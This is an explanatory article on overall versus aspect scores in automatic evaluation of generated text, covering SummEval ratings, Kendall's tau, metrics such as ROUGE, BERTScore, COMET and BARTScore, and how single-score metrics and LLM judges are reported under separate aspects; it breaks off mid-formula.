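# Overall scores and aspect scores in the automatic evaluation of generated text

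## What is the difference between an overall score and an aspect score?

In automatic evaluation of generated text, one program scores what another program has written, such as a summary, a translation, or a reply in a conversation. Developers rely on it because human raters are too slow and expensive to read thousands of outputs every time a system changes. Some of these programs give an overall score, which is one number for the quality of the whole text (some papers say "holistic score"). Others give aspect scores. An aspect is one named quality of a text, such as fluency, and an aspect score rates only that quality. Papers also call an aspect a dimension or a criterion.

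Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, write evaluation as a function, $y = f(h, a, S)$, where $h$ is the text to rate, $a$ is the aspect, and $S$ is any other text the evaluator needs, such as the article behind a summary. The function $f$ can be a person with a rating form or a piece of software. Many popular metrics don't take an aspect as input. ROUGE, for example, is a single-score metric. It counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written one and returns a number, and a user can't choose whether that number measures fluency or accuracy. An evaluator that does accept an aspect can usually give an overall score too, since a user can enter "overall quality" as the aspect. Fu and colleagues do this for machine translation, where one of their aspects is how good the text is overall. However, a user can't work out the separate aspect scores from an overall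 score alone.

### Two faulty summaries of one news story

A guard outside Buckingham Palace slipped on a manhole cover, and a tourist filmed him. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, a widely used collection of rated news summaries, print three machine-written summaries of this story with the average ratings of three experts, on a scale from 1 to 5. One summary is good and has 5.0 for everything. The other two are faulty:

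| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, with wrong facts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Correct, with stuttering sentences | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

The smooth summary opens with the tourist and continues "he lost his footing", so the tourist seems to be the one who fell. It later describes the incident as "caught on a manhole cover". Nearly all its sentences are well formed, and the experts gave it 4.7 for fluency. The stuttering summary has its facts right, but it describes the incident as caught on "camera camera camera" and repeats within one sentence that the guard drops his rifle.

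The two means differ by only 0.3. The stuttering summary is ahead by 3.0 points on consistency and behind by 3.0 on fluency. These gaps cancel, so the whole difference between the means comes from coherence and relevance, where the summaries are fairly close. Weighting the aspects differently would change the totals. An editor with time to fix grammar but not to check facts would want the stuttering summary, but means of 3.3 and 3.6 would barely help that editor choose.

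### The four aspects

Coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance have precise meanings in SummEval, and they differ in what a rater has to read.

| Aspect | What the rater judges | What the rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Whether the sentences build on one another to form an organized whole | The summary |
| Consistency | Whether the source article supports every statement | The summary and the article |
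| Fluency | Whether each sentence is grammatical and free of formatting errors | The summary, one sentence at a time |
| Relevance | Whether the summary selects the important content and leaves out the rest | The summary and the article |

Fabbri and colleagues took their wording for coherence and fluency from the guidelines of the Document Understanding Conference, a series of shared tasks in summarization. Fluency concerns individual sentences and coherence concerns the summary as a whole, so a summary made of faultless sentences in a senseless order is fluent but incoherent.

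Consistency measures whether the article supports the summary, so even a true statement counts against the summary if the article does not support it. Relevance also covers length, and raters were told to mark down summaries that were too long or contained redundant material. The aspects can therefore overlap. A repeated phrase is redundant, which bears on relevance, but it can also spoil a sentence or the flow between sentences. In the palace story, the experts penalized the repetition almost entirely under fluency and still gave the repetitive summary 4.3 for relevance.

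The same aspect name can mean different things in different datasets. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, who released the summarization dataset *Newsroom* (2018), also asked people to rate "relevance", but their question was whether the details in the summary were consistent with those in the article, which SummEval calls "consistency". Fu and colleagues define consistency by asking whether a text is consistent in the information it provides, which a reader could take to mean only that the text does not contradict itself. Anyone who compares results for "relevance" or "consistency" across datasets therefore has to look up the question each term stands for.

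### The ratings in SummEval

For SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues randomly picked 100 articles from the test set of CNN/DailyMail, a large corpus of news stories with short human-written summaries. They gathered summaries of these articles produced by models released between 2017 and 2019. Five crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and three experts rated every summary on all four aspects. Two of the experts had published conference papers on summarization, and the third had written a senior thesis on it. Each rater saw the article with a group of summaries in random order, and every group included the corpus's human-written summary as a common point of comparison.

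In a second round, the experts reviewed scores that differed from a colleague's by more than two points, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance), rose from roughly 0.4 to roughly 0.7. The crowd workers' ratings barely correlated with the experts', and Fabbri and colleagues used only the expert ratings to test metrics. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) used 700 of the dataset's summaries to test LLM judges, which are large language models that rate texts, and treated the mean of three human ratings on each aspect as the correct answer.

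SummEval's raters gave no overall rating because the form had no question about overall quality. *From COMET to COMES* (Krubiński and Pecina, 2022) compares several collections of rated summaries and finds an overall rating in one, by Stiennon and colleagues, but not in SummEval. A researcher who wants a single human score from SummEval has to derive it from the aspect ratings. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) averages the four aspects, while *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) uses the relevance rating alone as the measure of summary quality. Both choices are defensible, but a metric that correlates well with one score may not correlate well with the other, and "correlation with human judgment on SummEval" could refer to either.

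Even the number of systems varies between papers. Fabbri and colleagues count 16, and 16 systems times 100 articles times eight raters gives their total of 12,800 annotations. Deutsch and colleagues also use 16, but Wei and Jia count 17 in the same dataset, as do Krubiński and Pecina. The most likely explanation is that some papers count two versions of a model called Pegasus separately. The current version of Fabbri and colleagues' paper lists ratings for both, which makes 17 rated outputs from 16 models. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) also note on the data page, *Summarization Repository*, that they updated the annotation file to include all models from the paper, so an early download may have had fewer systems than a later one.

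### References, and how researchers test a metric

A reference is a human-written text that a metric compares with the generated one. SummEval has eleven references for each article, the original from CNN/DailyMail and ten that crowd workers wrote later. A rater can judge all four aspects from the summary and the article, without a reference. Metrics such as ROUGE need references because they score a summary only by its similarity to them.

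A reference can itself be a poor summary, though. The three experts also rated the original CNN/DailyMail summaries, giving them average scores of 3.26 for coherence, 4.47 for consistency, 4.79 for fluency and 3.77 for relevance. BART, one of the systems, scored higher on all four. Many of these references are bullet points run together into a paragraph, which harms coherence, and some contain hyperlinks or teasers for other stories, which the experts treated as unsupported content. Making a summary more like such a reference could therefore raise its ROUGE score while lowering its quality.

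Researchers test a metric through meta-evaluation. They score a set of texts with the metric, collect human ratings of the same texts, and compute the correlation between the two. ROUGE runs from 0 to 1 and the SummEval ratings from 1 to 5, but the scales don't have to match because a correlation depends only on whether the two rise and fall together. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the relation is to a straight line, and Spearman's does the same using ranks. Wei and Jia warn, citing earlier work on machine translation, that a single very good or very bad system can inflate Pearson's coefficient.

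Deutsch and colleagues prefer Kendall's tau, because people mostly use metrics to decide which of two systems is better, and tau looks at exactly that. It takes every possible pair of items and checks whether the metric and the human raters put the pair in the same order. If $P$ pairs agree, $Q$ pairs disagree and there are no ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}.$$

As *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation evaluation* (2019) puts it in plain terms, tau is the percentage of pairs that agree minus the percentage that disagree. It is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The version that Deutsch and colleagues use also handles ties:

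$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)}},$$

where $T$ is the number of pairs tied only in the metric's scores and $U$ the number tied only in the human ratings.

The table illustrates this with four of the systems in SummEval. It shows each system's average ROUGE-1 score, which measures overlap in single words, and its average expert ratings, all from Fabbri and colleagues. The last row is derived from the numbers above it.

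| System | ROUGE-1 | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.448 | 4.00 | 4.93 | 4.93 | 4.23 |
| BART | 0.442 | 4.18 | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.25 |
| Fast-abs-rl | 0.406 | 2.38 | 4.67 | 4.50 | 3.52 |
| Pointer Generator | 0.392 | 3.29 | 4.65 | 4.79 | 3.55 |
| *Tau with ROUGE-1* | | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Four systems make six pairs. For coherence, ROUGE-1 scores and expert ratings give the same order in the four pairs that compare T5 or BART with one of the weaker systems. They give opposite orders for the two weaker systems and for T5 and BART, where ROUGE-1 is higher for T5 but the experts preferred BART. Tau is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. For consistency, only the order of T5 and BART differs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

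The ROUGE-1 column is the same in all four calculations, so the four correlations differ only because the human ratings do. Tau depends only on how the systems are ranked, so BART's lead of 0.01 over T5 on consistency counts as much as Pointer Generator's lead of 0.91 over Fast-abs-rl on coherence. With so few systems, reversing one pair changes tau by 1/3.

Tau changes in finer steps when all of SummEval's systems are included. Krubiński and Pecina report a tau of 0.3971 between coherence and chrF, a metric that counts shared sequences of characters. Seventeen systems make 136 pairs, and 95 agreements and 41 disagreements give a tau of 54/136, or 0.3971. Sixteen systems would make 120 pairs, which can't give 0.3971 unless there are ties, so the arithmetic supports the count of 17. Wei and Jia report the error rate over pairs. Against their average of the four aspects, ROUGE put about 30%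 of the pairs in the wrong order, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.4.

### Ranking systems and ranking summaries

The calculations so far compared averages for whole systems. A metric can also face a harder task, which is to pick the better of two summaries of the same article. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, set out the two levels formally. Let $x_i^j$ be the metric's score for system $i$'s summary of article $j$, and $z_i^j$ the human score for the same summary, with $N$ systems and $M$ articles. The system-level correlation averages over the articles first, which gives each system one average metric score $\bar{x}_i$ and one average human score $\bar{z}_i$, and correlates afterwards:

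$$r_{\text{sys}} = \text{corr}\big((\bar{x}_1, \dots, \bar{x}_N),\ (\bar{z}_1, \dots, \bar{z}_N)\big)$$

The summary-level correlation does it the other way round. It correlates the scores within each article and then averages the results:

$$r_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{corr}\big((x_1^j, \dots, x_N^j),\ (z_1^j, \dots, z_N^j)\big)$$

On SummEval, a system-level figure is one correlation over 16 or 17 points, and a summary-level figure is the mean of a hundred correlations, each over 16 or 17 points.

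The two can come apart completely. Here is an invented case with three systems and two articles:

| System | Article 1, people | Article 1, metric | Article 2, people | Article 2, metric | Average, people | Average, metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.4 |
| B | 2 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| C | 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.2 |

The average human scores and the average metric scores both rank A above B above C, so the system-level tau is 1. Within each article, the two sets of scores put only one of the three pairs of summaries in the same order, so tau is −0.33 for both articles, and so is the summary-level correlation. The errors on single summaries cancel in the averages. A developer could use this metric to rank systems, but using it to choose which summary to show a reader would be worse than tossing a coin.

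The terms are not standard. Deutsch and colleagues use "summary-level" for what Fu and colleagues call "sample-level". *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) also uses "sample-level" for this, but uses "summary-level" for a single correlation over all the summaries pooled together, which Fu and colleagues call "dataset-level". Pooling changes the task, because a metric can then get credit for giving higher scores to all the summaries of an easy article, even if it cannot tell those summaries apart. Deutsch and colleagues also mention the pooled definition, but use the per-article one because recent work on metrics does.

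System-level correlations often look high, but they rest on few data points. In their 2022 paper, Deutsch and colleagues resampled the SummEval articles and found that the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between ROUGE-2 (overlap in two-word sequences) and the relevance ratings ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric could be useless or excellent. Part of this uncertainty comes from scoring each system on only the 100 articles that people had rated. When Deutsch and colleagues averaged the metrics' scores over the whole test set of 11,490 articles instead, the intervals on SummEval became about half as wide.

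A metric's correlation with human judgments also depends on which systems are compared. The systems in such a collection vary a lot in quality, and most metrics can separate the weak from the strong. But new systems are usually only slightly better than old ones. In the papers that Deutsch and colleagues surveyed, the average reported gain on CNN/DailyMail was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1, on a scale of 0 to 100. They found almost no correlation between ROUGE-1 and the human ranking for pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart. Because the intervals around these correlations are so wide, a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between a metric's correlation with coherence and its correlation with fluency is weak evidence that it tracks one better than the other.

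## How does a metric with one score come to be reported under coherence or fluency?

Papers that compare metrics often include a table with a row for each metric and a column for each aspect. A metric such as ROUGE produces only one score per text, so researchers fill its row by correlating that score separately with the human ratings of each aspect, such as coherence or consistency. This is a form of proxy reporting, which means presenting a single-score metric's number, or its correlation with human ratings, as a result for a particular aspect.

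*Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) includes a three-sentence summary about the footballer Harry Kane, covering his nomination for two awards, his "release" from the ceremony, and his appearance in an animation. On a scale from 0 to 1, experts gave the summary 1.00 for fluency, 0.33 for relevance, 0.25 for consistency and 0.00 for coherence. Its ROUGE-1 score is 0.44, and a researcher who reports ROUGE-1 under all four aspects has to use that one score in each calculation.

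### What ROUGE, BERTScore and COMET compute

ROUGE stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. ROUGE-1 counts the words that a generated text shares with a reference. Suppose the reference is "the guard slipped on a manhole cover" (seven words) and the generated sentence is "a guard slipped outside the palace" (six words). They share four words: "a", "guard", "slipped" and "the". Recall is the shared fraction of the reference, 4/7 or 0.57, and precision is the shared fraction of the generated text, 4/6 or 0.67. The F score combines the two:

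$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{8}{13} \approx 0.62$$

ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. Here are the F scores of three invented sentences against the same reference:

| Generated sentence | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
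|---|---|---|---|
| a guard slipped outside the palace | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| a tourist slipped on the manhole cover | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| cover manhole a on slipped guard the | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

The last sentence is the reference with its words in reverse order, and it gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score because ROUGE-1 ignores word order. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L give it lower scores. But the second sentence, which has the wrong person falling, scores higher than the true first sentence on all three versions, because a single wrong word lowers the score only slightly when the rest of the wording matches.

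According to *BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021), Lin designed ROUGE to match human scores for semantic coverage, which means how many of the reference's units of content appear in the summary. The paper describes BLEU, the corresponding overlap metric for machine translation, as aiming at adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning) and fluency, and it doesn't mention coherence in describing either metric.

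BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model called BERT turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, a vector, which depends on the words around it. Tokens with similar meanings in context tend to get similar vectors, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how close they are. If $r_i$ are the vectors of the reference and $h_j$ those of the generated text, then

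$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_i \max_j \cos(r_i, h_j), \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{|h|}\sum_j \max_i \cos(r_i, h_j).$$

BERTScore's recall is the average cosine similarity between each reference token and its best match in the generated text. Its precision is the average between each generated token and its best match in the reference. If the reference is "guard slipped" and the generated text is "soldier fell", ROUGE-1 is zero because the texts share no words. But if the cosine similarity is 0.8 between "soldier" and "guard", 0.7 between "fell" and "slipped", and lower for the other pairs, BERTScore's precision and recall are both 0.75. Yuan and colleagues class BERTScore with metrics that measure semantic equivalence, or whether two texts mean the same thing.

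Neither ROUGE nor BERTScore learns from human ratings. COMET does. As Andrews put it in *COMET* (2021), the announcement by the translation company Unbabel, it predicts human judgments of translation quality. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\text{COMET}(s, h, r) = f_\theta(\text{enc}(s), \text{enc}(h), \text{enc}(r)),$$

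where $s$ is the source text, $h$ the machine translation and $r$ a reference translation. A multilingual language model, the encoder, turns each of the three into a vector. A small neural network $f_\theta$ takes the three vectors together and outputs one number. During training, the software adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between this number and a human score for the same translation.

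The human scores come from two procedures. In Direct Assessment, a rater places the translation on a continuous quality scale. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics, raters mark individual errors, from which researchers compute a score. Krubiński and Pecina note that both procedures yield a single number for overall quality, and that COMET therefore outputs an overall score. A later version, *COMET-22* (Rei, de Souza and colleagues, 2022), also outputs one score, although its training data are more detailed. It combines a model trained on Direct Assessments with one that also learned to tag single words as good or bad.

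*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* describes COMET as capturing several aspects of quality, including fluency, grammaticality and adequacy. That is plausible if the raters took all of these into account, but COMET's single score doesn't separate them.

Reporting a single score under an aspect requires more assumptions for some metrics than for others. A paper that reports COMET under fluency uses overall quality as a stand-in for fluency. A paper that reports ROUGE under fluency assumes both that similarity to a reference is a sign of quality and that quality is a sign of fluency. Zhong and colleagues question the first of these assumptions, citing Belz and Gatt's argument that the ability to produce human-like text may have nothing to do with how well a system does its task.

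### Correlating one score with four sets of ratings

Fabbri and colleagues filled such a table for SummEval. The excerpt below gives system-level values of Kendall's tau. The last two rows are simple statistics that they treated like any other metric. One is the length of the summary, and the other, which they call density, measures the length of the passages the summary copies from the article.

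| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore, precision | 0.06 | −0.19 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore, recall | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| BERTScore, F | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Length | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Density | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

With 136 pairs of systems, these correlations translate back into counts. ROUGE-1 puts the systems in one order. That order agrees with the experts on 85 pairs for coherence, 104 for consistency, 103 for fluency and 96 for relevance. (The fluency count allows for one tied pair, which the printed value of 0.5240 implies.)

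Ranking the systems by summary length agrees with the consistency ratings on 97 pairs, only seven fewer than ROUGE-1, even though length doesn't measure consistency. Density does better than ROUGE-1. All these cells come from the same procedure, so a high value doesn't establish that a metric measures the aspect at the top of the column. The high values under consistency surprised Fabbri and colleagues, who suggest that they may arise because most of the systems copied heavily from the articles. They expected the low values under coherence, since matching words against a reference reveals little about how one sentence leads to the next.

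The pattern across a row also depends on how researchers compute the correlations. Yuan and colleagues correlated ROUGE-1 with the same four sets of ratings at the level of single summaries, using Spearman's coefficient. They report 0.17 for coherence, 0.16 for consistency, 0.12 for fluency and 0.33 for relevance. Relevance is highest and fluency lowest, whereas in the system-level table fluency is nearly the highest. A reader who took the row as a profile of what ROUGE-1 measures would get a different profile from each paper.

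Zhong and colleagues also report these summary-level figures. They conclude that similarity metrics do relatively well on relevance, but "are not qualified metrics for the other dimensions due to the poor correlation". The conclusion is sensible, but poor correlation is a weak reason for it, because the system-level correlation of 0.53 would then be some support for using ROUGE-1 to measure consistency. What ROUGE-1 computes is a stronger reason, and it applies at both levels.

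*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) describes an earlier conflict of this kind. Stent and colleagues found in 2005 that automatic metrics were better suited to adequacy than to fluency, but Reiter and Belz found in 2009 that most metrics correlated more strongly with fluency than with accuracy. The paper calls for more careful validation to establish which aspects the metrics capture.

The practice has spread to aspects that have little to do with summarization. *X-Eval* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) trains an evaluator that accepts aspects named by the user. The paper describes similarity metrics as giving one score that overlooks finer aspects, then reports ROUGE-L under four aspects of dialogue: 0.15 for naturalness, 0.20 for coherence, 0.30 for engagingness and 0.33 for groundedness. An attentive reader can work out from the paper's description of the metrics what the ROUGE-L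 row contains.

### Using a translation metric on summaries

Krubiński and Pecina tested whether COMET could evaluate summaries, using the article in place of the source text and the summary in place of the translation. COMET gives only one score, so they "compare this single overall score to all evaluation dimensions". They also built COMES, which has the same design except that the last layer of the network has four outputs, one each for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They trained it on SummEval's expert ratings. Both metrics also have a version that works without a reference.

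| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| COMET without reference | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| COMES | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| COMES without reference | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

These are system-level values of Kendall's tau, so they can be compared directly with those of Fabbri and colleagues. COMET beats every metric in the earlier table on coherence and relevance, although it was trained only on translations. When Krubiński and Pecina switched to a version that takes no reference, the correlation with consistency tripled and the correlation with coherence fell, although they made no change aimed specifically at consistency.

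COMET without a reference has no fluency output, but its correlation in the fluency column is 0.70, higher than that of the fluency output of either version of COMES. If we decided what a metric measures by correlation alone, COMET would be the better fluency metric.

COMES also had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on expert ratings of summaries, while COMET was not. Krubiński and Pecina trained ten COMES models, each on 80 of the articles, used ten articles to decide when to stop training, and tested each model on the remaining ten. This kept the test articles out of training, but the training data still included rated summaries from all 17 systems in the test. COMES could have benefited from learning to recognize patterns in each system's output.

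A test on other ratings supports this suspicion. Stiennon and colleagues had people rate a different set of news summaries for overall quality, accuracy, coverage and coherence. The coherence output of COMES reaches a tau of only 0.26 with these coherence ratings, while its relevance and fluency outputs both reach 0.63 and its consistency output reaches 0.57. Krubiński and Pecina call it surprising that the coherence output doesn't correlate best with the coherence ratings. An output named after an aspect can therefore track that aspect less well than the other outputs do.

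On the same summaries, COMET without a reference has a correlation of 0.92 with the overall ratings, 0.90 with coverage, 0.66 with accuracy and 0.48 with coherence. It does best on the kind of rating its developers trained it to predict, though they trained it on a different task. SummEval has no overall rating, so its table couldn't show this.

An appendix table in Krubiński and Pecina's paper separates single-score metrics more visibly. One column, headed "Score", holds the results of metrics with one output, such as COMET, and four others hold the outputs of COMES. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) later applied COMET to summaries too, comparing each summary with a reference but not with the source article. The paper describes this as probably the first use of COMET outside translation, although Krubiński and Pecina had published theirs three years earlier.

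### Changing the input but not the aspect

BARTScore looks more like an evaluator of separate aspects, because it can give several scores for one text. It relies on BART, a language model that reads one text and generates another. BARTScore doesn't have the model write anything. It takes a finished text $y$ and computes how probable the model finds each token, given another text $x$ and the tokens of $y$ so far:

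$$\text{BARTScore} = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \omega_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Yuan and colleagues give every token the same weight $\omega_t$, and Zhong and colleagues describe the result as an average. For three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30, and their average is −1.54. Scores range from minus infinity to 0, and a higher score means that $y$ is a more likely continuation of $x$ under the model.

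The user chooses which text goes where, and Yuan and colleagues name four options:

| Direction | Name | What they propose to use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Source to generated text | Faithfulness | Factuality and relevance, but also coherence and fluency |
| Reference to generated text | Precision | Cases where precision matters most |
| Generated text to reference | Recall | Coverage of the reference's content |
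| Average of precision and recall | F score | Overlap in meaning with the reference |

Changing the direction changes what the score measures, since the probability of a summary given the article isn't the probability of the reference given the summary. But the user still can't specify an aspect, and Yuan and colleagues use the first direction wherever the human ratings concern coherence, fluency or factual correctness. A summary therefore gets the same score for all three. The argument for this is that a well-trained model should assign low probability to text that is clumsy, disjointed or contradicts the source. That may be true, but then all these faults lower the same score.

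The papers differ on relevance. Yuan and colleagues state that they also use the source-to-text direction when the source and the generated text are both ordinary language, which would cover all four of SummEval's columns. Zhong and colleagues write that they follow the original paper in using that direction for coherence, consistency and fluency, and the summary-to-reference direction for relevance. Yet both papers report the same correlations: 0.448, 0.382, 0.356 and 0.356. It is therefore unclear whether three or four of the columns in this row come from a single score per summary.

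The correlations in this row also depend on which version of BART is used for scoring. The figures above come from a version trained further on CNN/DailyMail summaries. With the original model, Yuan and colleagues report correlations of 0.322 for coherence, 0.311 for consistency, 0.248 for fluency and 0.264 for relevance. The extra training raises all four, which suggests that the model became better at recognizing good news summaries in general.

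Yuan and colleagues write that BARTScore can evaluate text from seven perspectives. Their evidence is that it correlates well with the human ratings for each perspective, compared with other metrics. They state which direction they chose and why, so a careful reader can work out how the columns overlap. The word "perspectives" makes the overlap harder to notice because it suggests seven different scores.

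### Picking the best variant for each column

Some metrics have several variants, and a researcher can pick a different one for each aspect. USR, a metric for dialogue, for example, includes a score from a language model, a score from a model that retrieves replies, and an overall score that combines several parts. Zhong and colleagues, who used USR as a baseline for their evaluator UniEval, say they chose "the score with the best correlation for each dimension". USR's Spearman correlations in their table are 0.33 for naturalness, 0.38 for coherence, 0.47 for engagingness and 0.45 for groundedness.

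Choosing this way requires the human ratings from the test set. Someone with new texts and no ratings couldn't know which variant to use for coherence, so the row describes a selection made in hindsight. Picking the highest of several uncertain correlations also tends to overstate how well the chosen variant would do on other data. In this paper the overstatement works against the proposed method, UniEval, which had to beat the best USR variant in every column and did, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.61. But the row can mislead someone who reads it on its own as a description of USR. Liu and colleagues print the same USR figures in *X-Eval*.

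BERTScore's results in SummEval can depend heavily on which of its three versions is reported. On consistency, the recall version scores 0.66 and the F version scores 0.04. Krubiński and Pecina reprint only the F version, so a reader of their table would conclude that BERTScore is useless for consistency, although the recall version alone would make it look like one of the best metrics. Taking the best value in each column would give a row of 0.21, 0.66, 0.49 and 0.43, which no single version achieves.

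Zhong and colleagues also reuse evaluators trained for one aspect. They made four versions of UniEval, each trained to answer a yes-or-no question about a single aspect, and tested every version on all four aspects. In their table, they underline each correlation for an aspect the evaluator wasn't trained on. This is the clearest marking in any of these papers, since readers will see it even if they skip the text.

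The version trained for relevance has a Spearman correlation of 0.46 with relevance and 0.54 with coherence. The version trained for coherence has almost the same correlation with coherence, 0.55. So even an evaluator's highest correlation may not be with the aspect it was trained for.

### LLM judges that accept no criterion

Proxy reporting can still occur with LLM judges, because some of them have a fixed task. A user can ask a general-purpose language model about any aspect, but AUTO-J, TIGERScore and InstructScore are language models trained specially for evaluation, and they return an overall verdict. TIGERScore and InstructScore also mark errors in the text.

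Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Themis*, present a judge of that name which does accept a criterion, and compare it with these three. An early table in the paper marks the three as lacking "flexibility", which in this paper means support for aspects chosen by the user. In the description of the experiments, Hu and colleagues explain that most metrics and models don't support specific aspects and that "we calculate the results of different aspects using their overall scores". They add that earlier work did the same. Their full results on SummEval include these rows, in Spearman correlations:

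| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTO-J | 0.245 | 0.131 | 0.154 | 0.262 | 0.198 |
| TIGERScore | 0.381 | 0.427 | 0.363 | 0.366 | 0.384 |
| InstructScore | 0.328 | 0.232 | 0.260 | 0.211 | 0.258 |
| Themis | 0.566 | 0.600 | 0.571 | 0.474 | 0.553 |

The disclosure is explicit but far from the numbers. The SummEval table is in an appendix, and its caption doesn't mention that three of these rows are each based on one overall rating, while the Themis row is based on four different ones. The disclosure also covers the older metrics. In the dialogue results, COMET-22 has a correlation of 0.54 with how interesting a reply is, although it was trained to score translations.

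Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *OpeNLGauge*, also mark AUTO-J, TIGERScore and InstructScore as having no customizable aspects. They then list all three in results for QAGS, a dataset of summaries with human ratings of factual consistency only. The averages are 0.226 for AUTO-J, 0.504 for TIGERScore and 0.072 for InstructScore, the same as in the results of Hu and colleagues. QAGS has only one aspect, so the results have no row of repeated scores to make a reader suspicious. Readers have to look at the checkmarks in the earlier table to see that these judges weren't asked about consistency.

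A judge can correlate well on a criterion without being asked about it. Hu and colleagues ran a further test on tasks that Themis had not seen in training. AUTO-J, which can't take a criterion, reached a correlation of 0.386 on politeness, ahead of Themis at 0.349 and GPT-4 at 0.338, which can both take politeness as a criterion. On clarity, AUTO-J was slightly ahead of Themis and well ahead of GPT-4. These are two columns out of ten, and Themis did better on average.

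*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) compares overall scores and aspect scores from the same model, using essays by language learners instead of generated text. GPT-4.1's overall scores correlated with human ratings of linguistic complexity at 0.927, while its complexity scores correlated with them at 0.848. For the writer's "willingness", one of the rated aspects of attitude, Qwen 2.5's overall scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.754 and its willingness scores at 0.457. The human overall ratings of these essays also correlated strongly with the human aspect ratings, so a good overall score was bound to correlate well with the human ratings of every aspect.

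### What such a cell says

These tables have a reasonable defence. A new evaluator needs baselines, and as Zhong and colleagues point out, most aspects have no standard evaluator of their own. A metric's correlation with coherence ratings is also a fact about it, even if its developers didn't design it to measure coherence. Leaving such cells blank can hide important results. The 0.70 for COMET under fluency shows that the fluency output of COMES brought no improvement there, and the row for summary length sets a minimum that any serious metric of consistency should exceed.

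The defence holds for the number if the reader interprets it correctly. The entry of 0.25 for ROUGE-1 under coherence means that when Fabbri and colleagues ranked these 17 outputs by average ROUGE-1 score, the order matched that of the experts' average coherence ratings in 85 of 136 pairs. It doesn't show that ROUGE-1 measured coherence in any summary, that a more coherent summary would get a higher score, or that the agreement would hold for other systems.

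A single-score metric is also limited in a way that the separate cells don't show. If it ranks one text above another, it does so in every column. In the palace story, the stuttering summary was ahead on consistency and behind on fluency, so any single score has to be wrong about one of the two. The same happens with whole systems. In the average ratings that Fabbri and colleagues print, coherence and consistency put at least 49 of the 136 pairs of systems in opposite orders. A single-score metric gets each of those pairs wrong in one column or the other. Each error lowers tau by 2/136 from its maximum of 1, so the metric's correlations with coherence and consistency can't add up to more than

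$$2 - \frac{2 \times 49}{136} \approx 1.28.$$

The sum is 0.78 for ROUGE-1 and 1.13 for COMET without a reference. For COMES it is 1.41 (0.69 + 0.72), which is higher than any single ranking of these systems could achieve. This sum is better evidence that the outputs of COMES really differ than any one of its cells, but its weak coherence result on the ratings by Stiennon and colleagues suggests that the gain may not carry over to other data.

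Averaging across the columns raises a further problem. The main table in *Themis* gives one average per dataset, and in this average a judge loses points both for judging badly and for giving one rating where the human raters gave four. Suppose that a judge's overall score were exactly the mean of the four human aspect ratings, that all four varied equally, and that every two of them correlated at $\rho$. Its Pearson correlation with each aspect would be

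$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 3\rho}{4}},$$

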